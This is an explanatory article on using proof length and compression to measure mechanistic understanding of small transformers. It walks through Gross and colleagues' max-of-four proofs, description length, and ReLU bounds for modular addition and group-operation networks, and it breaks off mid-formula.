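# Proof length and compression as measures of mechanistic understanding

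## What is proof length supposed to measure?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by reverse engineering the trained weights into steps a person can follow. It is hard to tell a good explanation of this kind from one that merely sounds right. One test is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof about the network and see how short the proof is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tried it on very small networks.

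The main networks that Gross and colleagues study receive four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and have to output the largest. Each is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only one layer. It turns each item of its input (a token, here one of the four numbers) into a vector. Its single attention head then mixes the vectors from the different positions, in proportions that depend on the tokens. The network produces 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and its output is the answer with the highest logit. Each network has about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

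Suppose someone wants a guarantee of that accuracy for one network. The obvious method is to run the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, and count the right answers. Gross told Filan in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that this takes a minute or so. It requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who has studied the weights could instead argue that the head gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, so whole families of inputs should come out right together, without running each one. This argument isn't needed for four numbers, but with twenty, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, which Gross and colleagues put at roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

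### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

All the proofs establish a theorem of one form. Let M be the network, t an input and l the correct label for it, and let D be a probability distribution over such pairs. A scoring function f compares the label with the network's output. The theorem gives a lower bound b on the expected score s̄:

s̄ = E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, for (l, t) drawn from D.

For the four-number task, D makes every sequence equally likely, and f is 1 when the highest logit belongs to the true maximum and 0 otherwise, so s̄ is accuracy. One could instead make f a loss that penalises confident mistakes, or have D give extra weight to inputs where an error would do more harm. The proofs split the inputs into cases, bound the worst result within each case and average over the cases, so a new D mostly changes the weights in the average. Gross warned Filan that the bounds might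 be much worse, though the proof strategy could stay the same.

Most earlier work on formally verifying neural networks proved that small changes to a given input do not change the output. The theorem here concerns performance over the whole range of inputs.

A proof consists of a computation, C, and a general argument, Q. C takes a set of weights and returns a number. Q proves that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true expected score of the network with those weights. To get a theorem about a particular network, one runs C on its weights and takes the result as b. The record of that run, together with Q, is the proof. In practice, C is a function in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Gross and his co-authors worked out Q on paper, although a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) could handle it too.

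For the method that runs the model on every input, C loops through the sequences, counts the right answers, and divides by the number of sequences. Q takes one line, because the output of C equals the accuracy by definition and so cannot exceed it.

Proofs that take less compute need a more sophisticated C and a longer Q, which must still show that C's bound holds for any weights. An explanation of the network can suggest which C to write, but Q may not assume that the explanation is true. If C relies on a pattern that is weak in the actual weights, it returns a low bound and the theorem still holds. A mistaken explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false.

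One gap remains because Q is about real numbers, while a computer runs both C and the network in floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Gross and colleagues describe the two additional error bounds needed to close this gap. They expect existing methods to provide these bounds, but leave this to future work.

### What counts as length

Strictly, the length of the proof is the length of Q plus the length of the record of C's run. Gross and colleagues ignore Q, reasoning that even the list of weights is much longer than any reasonable Q, and use the amount of computation needed to run C as their measure of proof length.

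They report the amount of computation in two ways. One is a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, which they get by running their code on placeholder arrays that have shapes but no contents. Running the model on every four-number input takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs. The other is the rate at which the computation grows with the size of the problem. For a vocabulary of v tokens, sequences of length k and internal vectors of length d, running every input takes computation that grows as vᵏ⁺¹·k·d. Because k is in the exponent, the estimate rises to 2⁵⁴ FLOPs for five numbers and 2⁸⁶ for ten. Gross suggested to Filan that the best one could hope for may be a proof that needs computation proportional to the number of weights, which is little more than it takes to read them.

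These figures count only the computation needed to check a proof. They leave out the months a researcher may have spent studying the weights and any computation that helped in the search. Gross and colleagues apply this rule even to routine steps inside C. Some of their proofs use a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces ordered by size. Finding the decomposition requires a nontrivial algorithm, but they count only the computation needed to confirm that the pieces have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix. Similarly, if a long training run produces a complicated string that makes a proof easier to check, the string may go into the proof and the training run isn't counted.

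Proof length leaves out the work of finding the proof, just as mathematicians don't add failed attempts to the length of a published proof. A proof that took ten years to find but takes a second to check counts as short. Proof length therefore reflects how much checking time an explanation saves once somebody has it, not how much work interpretability takes. It also depends somewhat on the formal system used to write the proof. Gross and colleagues accept any system in which checking time grows in proportion to length.

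### Tightness, and the line that needs no understanding

A short proof may prove very little, so the method also measures bound tightness. This is the ratio b/s̄, the accuracy that the proof guarantees divided by the network's actual accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that the guarantee is exact. A bound near 0 is vacuous. For example, one of the shorter proofs in the paper guarantees an accuracy of about 0.0003% for networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time.

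It is easy to do well on either measurement alone. The null proof, that accuracy is at least 0%, holds for every network, even an untrained one, and takes no computation. The brute-force proof runs every input, so its bound is perfectly tight, but it takes the full amount of computation. A partial version might run only half of the inputs. If the network gets them all right, its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever happens on the other half. In general, with N equally likely inputs, a proof that runs m of them and finds the right answer each time guarantees an accuracy of at least b = m/N and takes a fraction m/N of the brute-force computation, so the bound rises linearly with computation.

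Filan asked whether this requires a network that makes no mistakes. It does not, because the work of finding a proof isn't counted. The prover can first identify the inputs the network gets right and include only those in the proof. The line then rises until it reaches the true accuracy s̄, after which further checking doesn't raise it.

Gross treats this line as the baseline for a proof with no understanding in it. The programme's hypothesis is that knowledge of the mechanism gets a prover above the line, with a better bound for the same compute or the same bound for less. Proofs that use little compute can be far above it. Using a millionth of the brute-force compute to run inputs gives a guarantee of 0.0001%, whereas a proof that uses a little knowledge of how the four-number networks work takes about four million times less compute than brute force and still guarantees about 95% on average.

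Understanding a network should help shorten proofs about it because a shorter proof has to cover many inputs with one case, whereas brute force treats every input separately. The bound stays tight only if the network processes those inputs alike, in some respect that C can verify with little computation. Knowing which inputs a network treats alike, and how, is a large part of what people mean by understanding it. Gross connected this with generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. Each of the four-number networks saw 384,000 sequences in training, fewer than 2.5% of those possible. A network that treated each input as a special case could hardly be right on nearly all the rest, so these networks must process many inputs in the same way, which a proof can exploit.

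According to that argument, understanding a network leads to short proofs. For proof length to measure understanding, short and tight proofs must also require insight into the network. Gross believes they do. He called the search for reasonably sized proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that it cannot succeed without understanding the network. This is a much stronger claim, and a few successes on small networks cannot settle it.

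Gross's interest moved from the guarantees proofs provide to their use as a measure of understanding. He told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks, that such proofs turned out to be very hard to find, and that practitioners could meanwhile use the framework to see which parts of a network they understand badly. He also had automated interpretability in mind. OpenAI had used one GPT model to label the neurons of another, and Gross found it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels. One can judge a proof by its length and its bound, and a system that optimises for those two numbers cannot improve them with an explanation that only sounds convincing.

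The guarantees are still appealing in their own right, because a proof has to account for even a small set of inputs on which the network behaves very badly. Ordinary testing on a random sample of inputs takes little compute and gives a good estimate of average performance, but as Filan pointed out, it may miss such a set.

### Description length

Gross summarises interpretability as compressing explanations and using proofs to measure the compression. In information theory, the description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language, and an object is regular if its description can be much shorter than a literal copy. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another records the tosses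 of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is appreciably shorter than the string itself. A string with about four 0s for every 1 but no other pattern falls in between, and compresses to roughly 7,200 bits. Most strings do not compress at all, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings, and fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

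If the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that prints a string and then halts is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Switching to another such language changes the complexity by at most a constant, however long the string is, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. For example, one can turn a Java program into a LISP program by putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it. For short strings the constant can outweigh everything else, so Grünwald and Vitányi regard the theory as one about how complexity grows, of little use for finding the exact complexity of a single object. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. One can search for shorter descriptions, but in general one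 can't know whether the shortest has been found. In practice people approximate the complexity by the size of the file that an ordinary compressor such as gzip produces.

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, turns this into a method for choosing between hypotheses. In its simplest, two-part form, MDL picks the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has the hypothesis. Grünwald illustrates this with curves through a scatter of points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, which makes the second term tiny, but its many coefficients make the first term large. A straight line takes few bits to state, but its large errors take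 many. The best polynomial usually has a degree somewhere in between. When H assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D|H), so the data take fewer bits to state the more probable H makes them.

The first term is a problem because the same hypothesis may be short in one code and long in another. With neural networks, the choice of code is hard to avoid. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about the probability distribution over weights that the researcher assumes in advance, which determines how many bits are needed to encode each setting of the weights.

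Proof length and program length are different measures, so a compact proof doesn't correspond to the one-line program, or brute force to the literal printout. Kolmogorov complexity counts the size of a program but not its running time. By that measure brute force would count as very short, because a few lines of code describe the loop over all inputs. It is long only because Gross and colleagues count every operation that the loop performs. Compact proofs also keep length and tightness separate, whereas the two-part score measures the hypothesis and its errors in bits and adds them. The compact-proof method therefore doesn't specify how many extra operations one more percentage point of guaranteed accuracy is worth.

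## How does understanding a small transformer shorten a proof about it?

Gross and colleagues build two families of proof that are shorter than brute force. Their cubic proof needs computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and their sub-cubic proofs need less than that. For the four-number networks, the cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The best type of sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ FLOPs and guarantees 70.2%. Each saving depends on a fact about the network that lets one calculation cover many inputs.

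### The three paths through the network

These one-layer transformers lack the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of nonlinear units that normally follows attention in a language model. The network represents each token as a vector of 32 numbers and adds a second vector for the token's position. Only the output at the last position counts, so the only attention that matters is what the last token gives to each of the four tokens, including itself. Researchers call the last token the query and the tokens it can attend to the keys.

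Let e_t be the vector for token t, and let q be the query. Leaving position aside, the attention score for token t is

s(q, t) = e_q Q Kᵀ e_tᵀ / √32,

where Q and K are 32-by-32 matrices of weights. The softmax function turns the four scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total: αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Two further matrices, V and O, transform the vector of each token, and a matrix U converts the result into 64 logits:

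logits = Σᵢ αᵢ · (e_tᵢ V O U) + e_q U.

Apart from softmax, every step here is a matrix multiplication. One can therefore multiply the matrices together in advance, which leaves three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The QK circuit gives the attention score for every pair of query and key.
- The OV circuit gives the amount that full attention to a token would add to each of the 64 logits.
- The direct path gives the amount that the query adds to each logit without going through the attention head.

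Two much smaller tables hold the effects of position on the attention scores and on the logits. This split is exact for any weights, so it doesn't yet explain how the network finds the largest number. That explanation has to come from the values that training put in the tables.

### Attending to the largest number and copying it

In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the query and rises steadily with the key. Gross and colleagues confirmed this with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the table into a sum of rank-one matrices, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Each matrix has a singular value that gives its size. Averaged over the 151 networks, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next largest about 13, so the table is very nearly a single rank-one matrix. The query side of that matrix is almost constant, and the key side increases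 with the size of the number.

The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the key. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as the number just below it. It gets about 12 times as much as a number two below, and about 140 times as much as a number four below.

In the OV table, the largest entry in a row is usually on the diagonal, so attending to 50, for example, raises the logit for 50 more than any other. The other entries in a row are about 22 lower on average. This copying fails for numbers below about 7, but that seldom matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

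The rest of the network has little effect on the output. Entries in the direct path are only about 2.5 in size, and position matters even less. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The explanation is therefore that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. This is only approximately true, because the small terms are not zero, and a proof has to account for them.

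### Pessimal ablation

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant with zeros, averages or values from another input, and check whether the network still performs well. A proof needs a harsher replacement, called pessimal ablation, which sets those parts to the possible values that hurt performance most. If the answer is still right, it must also be right with the actual values, which can't be worse.

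On the input 50, 46, 12, 20, according to the explanation, the head attends to 50 and copies it, and what it would copy from the other three numbers doesn't matter. In the network that Gross and colleagues examine most closely, full attention to the maximum typically puts the right answer at least 7 logits ahead of every other answer. Full attention to some other number could favour a wrong answer by about 43 logits. Pessimal ablation assumes that 46, 12 and 20 all have this effect and favour the same wrong answer.

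However, 50 gets about 140 times as much attention as 46, and far more than 12 or 20. The three smaller numbers can therefore reduce the lead of nearly 7 logits by only about 43/140 ≈ 0.3, so the model still gives the right answer. Even if all three were 46, the lead would shrink by less than 1 logit. Leaving aside the small effects of position and the direct path, this one calculation therefore covers all of the more than 400,000 inputs that contain a single 50 and three numbers no larger than 46.

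The ablation fails if 49 replaces 46. The number 50 now gets about 77% of the attention and 49 about 23%. Copying 50 gives the right answer a lead of roughly 0.77 × 7 ≈ 5.4 logits, but in the worst case 49 adds 0.23 × 43 ≈ 9.9 logits to a wrong answer. The proof therefore has to count this input as an error, although the network probably gets it right. Cases like this account for most of the accuracy that the shorter proofs fail to guarantee.

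The head adds a weighted average of rows from the OV table to the logits. The simplest lower bound on a weighted average, its smallest element, is too pessimistic here. It allows for the head giving the maximum no weight at all, which makes the guaranteed accuracy 0%. The proof needs a set of cases that is small enough to check and covers the worst that can happen on any real input, but leaves out cases as extreme as this one. Gross and colleagues call such a set a relaxation. Some of its cases may match no real input. The general argument Q establishes in advance which cases could be the worst, and the computation C then uses the network's actual weights to calculate how bad they are.

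### The cubic proof

The cubic proof uses pure sequences to reduce the number of cases. A pure sequence contains at most three different tokens: the maximum, the query in the last position, and one other token, which may appear more than once.

In the input 50, 12, 31, 20, the maximum is 50 and the query is 20. Replacing both middle numbers with 12 gives the pure sequence 50, 12, 12, 20. Replacing both with 31 gives 50, 31, 31, 20. Q proves that if the network answers both pure sequences correctly, it also answers the original correctly.

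The reason is a property of weighted averages. Choose any wrong answer and look at how far the attention head puts it ahead of the right one, so that a negative number is good. Suppose the four tokens have the following attention weights, before division by their total, and would push the wrong answer ahead by these amounts if they got all the attention:

| Token | Weight | Push towards the wrong answer |
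|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | −8 |
| 12 | 1 | 20 |
| 31 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

For the original input, the wrong answer's lead is the sum of weight times push, divided by the sum of the weights:

(−80 + 20 + 12 + 2) / (10 + 1 + 2 + 1) = −46/14 ≈ −3.3.

With 12 in both middle positions the lead is −38/13 ≈ −2.9, and with 31 in both it is −54/15 = −3.6. The mixed input's lead is −46/14, whose numerator and denominator are each halfway between those of the other two fractions, so it must lie between them. If the two positions draw different amounts of attention, the numerator and denominator are no longer exactly halfway, but the fraction still lies in between. The mixed input therefore can't be worse than the worse of the two pure sequences. The direct path doesn't change this, because it depends only on the query, which all three sequences share. For longer inputs, the same replacement can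 be made two tokens at a time.

Gross and colleagues describe this as a form of convexity. It relies on the architecture, which has one layer of attention and a direct path around it, and would hold even if the network attended to small numbers instead of large ones.

The proof must still account for the order of the tokens. The three positions before the query can hold the same tokens in up to six different orders, and each position has a slightly different effect. Q shows that the worst order always puts the copies of a repeated token next to each other when the positions are ranked by the attention they attract. C therefore needs to try only two arrangements, with the repeated token either in the positions that attract the most attention or in those that attract the least. Position also contributes to the logits through the OV circuit, and for this C takes the worst position, even if that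 choice is inconsistent with the arrangement. C can do this and still give a good bound because position has very little effect in this network. The same theorem would hold for a network that relied heavily on order, but the bound could be poor.

To see how much checking the pure sequences save, suppose the maximum is 50, the query is 20, and exactly one of the other three positions holds the maximum. The remaining two positions hold smaller numbers. C checks 50 pure sequences, one for each repeated number from 0 to 49. If the network passes all of them, it must be right on all 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences of this form, where the 3 counts the possible positions of the maximum. If only n of the 50 numbers pass, C counts as correct only the 3n² sequences in which the numbers in the remaining two positions both passed.

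Over all combinations, about 179,000 such checks replace nearly 17 million runs of the network. Each check also takes much less computation than a run, because C computes the tables once and afterwards mostly looks up entries and applies softmax to four scores. With a vocabulary of v tokens and sequences of length k, the computation grows as v³k². Since k is no longer an exponent, the method remains practical for much longer inputs.

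The average guarantee of 95.3% is about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. Part of the gap comes from assuming the worst about order and position, and part comes from a shortcut in how C compares answers. The network is wrong only if a single wrong answer beats the right one. In most cases, however, C finds the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token, then adds the results as if they all came from the same wrong answer.

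The cubic proof uses little of the explanation. It relies on the network having separate paths and on position being unimportant, but not on attention rising with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues expect the convexity theorems to apply more generally to tasks in which a network must retrieve one element of its input.

### Grouping the smaller numbers

A sub-cubic proof can't go through all combinations of maximum, query and third token, because there are on the order of 64³ = 262,144 of them. It has to group many third tokens into one case, and the QK circuit's tendency to attend more to larger numbers helps it do so.

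In the example of pessimal ablation, the contents of the OV table hardly mattered for numbers at least four below the maximum. C uses this by setting a gap, g. For a given maximum and query, it groups all the other tokens at least g below the maximum. It then assumes that these tokens draw as much attention away from the maximum as any token in the group could, and that this attention supports a wrong answer as strongly as attention to any of them could. If the right answer still wins, the model is correct on every sequence that combines this maximum and query with tokens from the group. C needs only one check for each combination of maximum, query and number of smaller tokens.

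The required gap depends on how quickly attention falls off. In the network that Gross and colleagues examine most closely, a token one below the maximum could typically do about 13 logits of damage relative to the maximum's contribution. A token three below could do about 1.1 logits of damage, and a token four below about 0.3. Most of the gaps they find are between 1 and 5. C counts a sequence as wrong if it has a smaller token inside the gap, as about 6.9% of sequences do in this network.

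The best gap varies from one combination to another. Finding all the gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the whole brute-force proof, but only checking time counts towards proof length. The proof includes a precomputed table of gaps, and C only has to check that each gap works.

Grouping the tokens still leaves some cubic computation. The direct path depends on the query and on the wrong answer under consideration, while the maximum's contribution through the OV circuit depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. Adding the two for every maximum, query and wrong answer would again take 64³ steps. C instead finds the worst value of each part separately, which means going through two tables of 4,096 entries, and adds these worst values.

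Decoupling is valid because the sum of the two worst values is at least as bad as any sum that can occur. But the two worst values may belong to different queries or different answers. With the grouping and this simple decoupling, the proofs guarantee an average accuracy of only 34.9%.

### The mean+diff trick

Much of that loss is avoidable. The general problem is to find a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) while looping over only two variables at a time. The simple method adds the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g. This gives a loose bound when f and g depend on y in opposite directions, because it uses one value of y for f and another for g.

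For example, let y run from 0 to 9. Let f(x, y) = 10y, and let g(y, z) = −10y plus some noise between −1 and 1. The 10y terms cancel, so the sum always lies between −1 and 1. The smallest value of f is 0, at y = 0, while g can be as low as −91, at y = 9. The simple method therefore gives a lower bound of −91 instead of −1.

The mean+diff trick transfers the part of f that depends on y to g before taking any minimum. Let f̄(y) be the average of f(x, y) over x. Then

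min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)],

where the first minimum on the right is over y and z, and the second is over x and y. In the example f̄(y) = 10y. The first bracket on the right contains only the noise, which is at least −1, and the second is always 0. The new bound is −1. If f also had noise of up to 1 in either direction, the trick would still give a bound no lower than −4, whereas the simple method could give −92.

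The inequality holds for any f and g, but it is useful only when f varies little with x. If f varies a lot, the trick can give a worse bound than the simple method. So one needs to know something about the functions to decide where to apply it.

In the proof, x is the query, y is the wrong answer and z is the maximum. C bounds the largest lead a wrong answer can have, so it takes maximums where the example takes minimums. The direct path gives more support to larger numbers, which are more often the maximum in the training data, but its support for a particular answer is nearly the same for every query. C can therefore average the direct path over queries, add this average to the OV contribution for the same answer, and use a worst-case bound only for the small differences that remain. It treats the attention on the maximum similarly, since this also depends little on the query.

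The trick uses the fact that the query has little influence in this network. It raises the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation. Both versions take 2²¹ FLOPs to the nearest power of two.

### Working with unmultiplied matrices

The proofs described so far multiply out all three large tables. With vectors of length d, the computation for each table grows as v²d. To save this computation too, a proof has to bound the effect of a product of matrices without calculating the product.

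For the QK circuit, Gross and colleagues use the finding that the table is almost rank one. C calculates the dominant rank-one part exactly, which is cheap, and puts an upper limit on the rest. Adding the same amount to all the attention scores makes no difference after softmax, so C only has to know how far apart two entries in the same row of the remainder can be. The max row-diff trick gives a limit on this. For a row vector a and a matrix B,

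max over i, j of [(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ] ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| · (the largest minus the smallest entry in row k of B).

If a = (2, −1) and B has the rows (3, 1) and (4, 0), the entries in the rows of B differ by 2 and 4, so the limit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The actual product is (2, 2), whose entries are equal because the contributions of the two rows cancel. If the second row were (0, 4), the product would be (6, −2) and the difference would be exactly 8. The trick ignores which entries in each row are large and which are small, so it gives the same limit in both cases, and that limit has to cover the worse one. But for a 64-by-32 matrix multiplied by a 32-by-64 matrix, the trick takes on the order of 4,000 steps, compared with about 131,000 for the full product.

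The limits obtained this way are loose but usable. In the closely examined network, each increase of 1 in the key raises the attention score by about 7 before the division by √32. After Gross and colleagues remove the dominant parts of the matrices, the entries in a row of the remainder differ by at most 1.85, about a quarter of that step. A limit on this difference calculated from the singular values of the separate matrices is about 43, so C would have to allow for a number six below the maximum getting as much attention as the maximum. The max row-diff trick reduces the limit to about 5.7, less than one step.

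They use the same approach for the direct path, which is small and varies little with the query. The effect on the average guarantee is as follows:

| Table that C does not multiply out | Guarantee with the max row-diff trick | Guarantee with SVD alone |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Direct path | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 61.0% | 0.0003% |

These proofs guarantee less than the 70.2% available when C multiplies out every table, and they save hardly any computation for networks this small. All of them take between 2²¹ and 2²² FLOPs. Avoiding the full QK table makes that part of the computation scale as vd² instead of v²d, but with v = 64 and d = 32 this is only a factor of two, and checking the decomposition adds work. The saving would be significant with a vocabulary much larger than the length of the vectors.

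C depends on the QK table being nearly rank one, but it takes the values in the dominant part directly from the weights. It doesn't need a description of those values, such as that the key side rises steadily with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues point out that an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to produce such a description, because proofs of this length don't require it. A person who wants to know how the network works would probably consider it the most important part of the explanation.

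The treatment of the QK circuit that needs the least computation never multiplies two large matrices, and its computation grows only as vd, in proportion to the number of entries in the matrices. The average guarantee then drops to 31.6%, or to 28.3% if C handles the direct path in the same way. The small terms remaining in the separate matrices look like noise, and without a known pattern in them, C has to allow for the worst case, in which they reinforce one another at every multiplication.

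All 100 sub-cubic variants that Gross and colleagues tried multiply out the OV table, so that part of the computation still grows as v²d in every sub-cubic proof. The table has to make the diagonal entry the largest in nearly all of its 64 rows, although the information about each token passes through a vector of only 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues can confirm that the table copies by looking at its entries, but they found no description of how the separate matrices achieve this that would let C confirm it with less computation.

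## Does the result hold for networks with nonlinear layers?

Gross and colleagues could multiply chains of matrices into single tables because the four-number networks have no MLP. An MLP puts a nonlinear function between two of the matrices, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Which numbers become zero depends on the input, so no single table can replace the chain. A chain of ten 100-by-100 matrices can be multiplied into one matrix with 10,000 entries, but with ReLU between them, all 100,000 entries matter. Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. He and two groups of co-authors tried compact proofs on small ReLU networks in 2024.

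### Modular addition as numerical integration

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The attention heads give both numbers the same fixed weight, so the interesting part of the computation happens in an MLP with 512 neurons. The trained networks give the correct answer for all 59² = 3,481 possible pairs.

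Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. For a frequency k, which is a multiple of 2π/59, the network represents the inputs a and b as points on a circle at the angles ka and kb. The average of the two points lies in the direction k(a+b)/2, and the MLP doubles this angle to get k(a+b), which the network needs. The last layer then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. The network that Yip and colleagues examine most closely does this for four frequencies and adds up the scores. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling in 2023 by running the MLP on every pair of inputs, which counts as brute force for the purposes of a proof.

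Yip and colleagues found out how the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and its phase φᵢ determines which angles make it active. The phase of its effect on the output is almost exactly twice as large. Apart from a scale factor that all the neurons share, the score for answer c at one frequency is

Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of neuron i. A sum like this is also the standard way to estimate the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the term as its height. If many neurons have phases spread around the circle, the sum comes close to the integral

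∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)),

taken over the full circle, which is the score the network needs.

A small example has 12 neurons with phases 30° apart, each with a weight of 2π/12 ≈ 0.52, and a, b and c all equal to 0. The neuron at 0° contributes a height of 1. The two at ±30° contribute 0.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43 each, and the two at ±60° contribute 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 each. The other seven contribute nothing because their cosines are zero or negative. The heights add up to about 1.37, and multiplying by the weight gives an area of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the integral. For a wrong answer half a circle away, every term changes sign and the score is −0.72, so even 12 neurons separate these two answers easily.

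### Bounding the layer without trying the inputs

A limit on the curve's steepness is enough to bound the difference between the sum and the integral. The slope always lies between −2 and 2, whatever a, b and c are. Within a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron's phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the centre, so the error in the area is at most w²/2. For n evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, the total error is at most 2π²/n. Since this bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, one pass over the neurons is enough to bound the error for every pair of inputs and every possible answer.

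With 12 neurons, the limit on the error is 1.6, although the actual error in the example is only 0.05. With 120 neurons, the limit falls to 0.16. It is so loose because it is calculated as if every rectangle erred in the same direction, but most of the errors cancel.

In the trained networks the phases are unevenly spaced and the weights differ, so Yip and colleagues add up the errors rectangle by rectangle. They also split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a table can handle it as before. They bound the error from the |x|/2 part and divide it by the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 is no better than assuming that this part outputs zero. Across the four frequencies, the actual error is between 0.03 and 0.05, and the proved bound is between 0.48 and 0.70. The proof shows that the integral accounts for much of what the layer does, but it overstates the error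 at least tenfold. If they treat ReLU as a whole, their best bounds are between about 0.8 and 1.3 on the same scale, and one of the four is vacuous because it exceeds 1.

Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to a gap in their own understanding. They know which phases the network uses, but not why these phases approximate the integral so well. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one stretch of the circle and too sparse in the next, but the researchers can't account for this without much more computation. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked closer and found something about the network that he had not understood. That fits the idea that proof length measures understanding, though it is one researcher's experience.

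In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output. These networks provide 358 combinations of network and frequency. The integral describes the layer well in 82% of these combinations, with measured errors below 0.1. In those cases, the median limit on the integration error is 47% of the integral's average size.

These limits don't guarantee accuracy, because they cover only one layer and leave out its bias terms and everything in a neuron's input except its main frequency. Some of what they leave out is important. When a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the main frequency carries hardly any signal. Most neurons also have a smaller component at twice their main frequency, which Yip and colleagues show favours the right answer in exactly these cases. They leave a proof that includes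 every term to future work. Their study therefore shows that understanding a ReLU layer makes it possible to bound the layer with little computation, but it doesn't show that a proof about the whole network would also need less computation.

### Three explanations of group multiplication

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtain accuracy guarantees for complete networks with a ReLU layer. Their networks learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other element unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The study's main example is S₅, whose elements are the 120 ways of rearranging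 five objects. Combining x and y, written xy, means carrying out one rearrangement after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. The network receives x and y, which gives 120² = 14,400 possible inputs, and has to output xy. It has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

Two teams had already reverse engineered networks trained on this task and reached different conclusions. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix. In their account, it multiplies the matrices for x and y to get the matrix for xy, then compares this product with the matrix for each possible answer. They did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

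Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network works with sets of rearrangements called cosets. In S₅, such a set typically contains every rearrangement that sends one particular object to a particular place. If xy is in a neuron's set, the contributions of x and y to that neuron cancel, and its output is near zero. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of all the answers outside the set. Together, neurons with different sets can rule out every answer except the right one. But many choices of weights fit this description, including some that would make a poor network.

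The explanation by Wu and colleagues is geometric. It is easiest to picture for S₄, the 24 rearrangements of four objects. If the objects sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. For S₅ the equivalent is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of points, b and b′, and there are neurons for every pair. All of them share one fixed direction, a. In an idealised network of this kind, the score for a possible answer z is

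score(z) = −Σ (b · R b′) · ReLU[a · (b − b′)],
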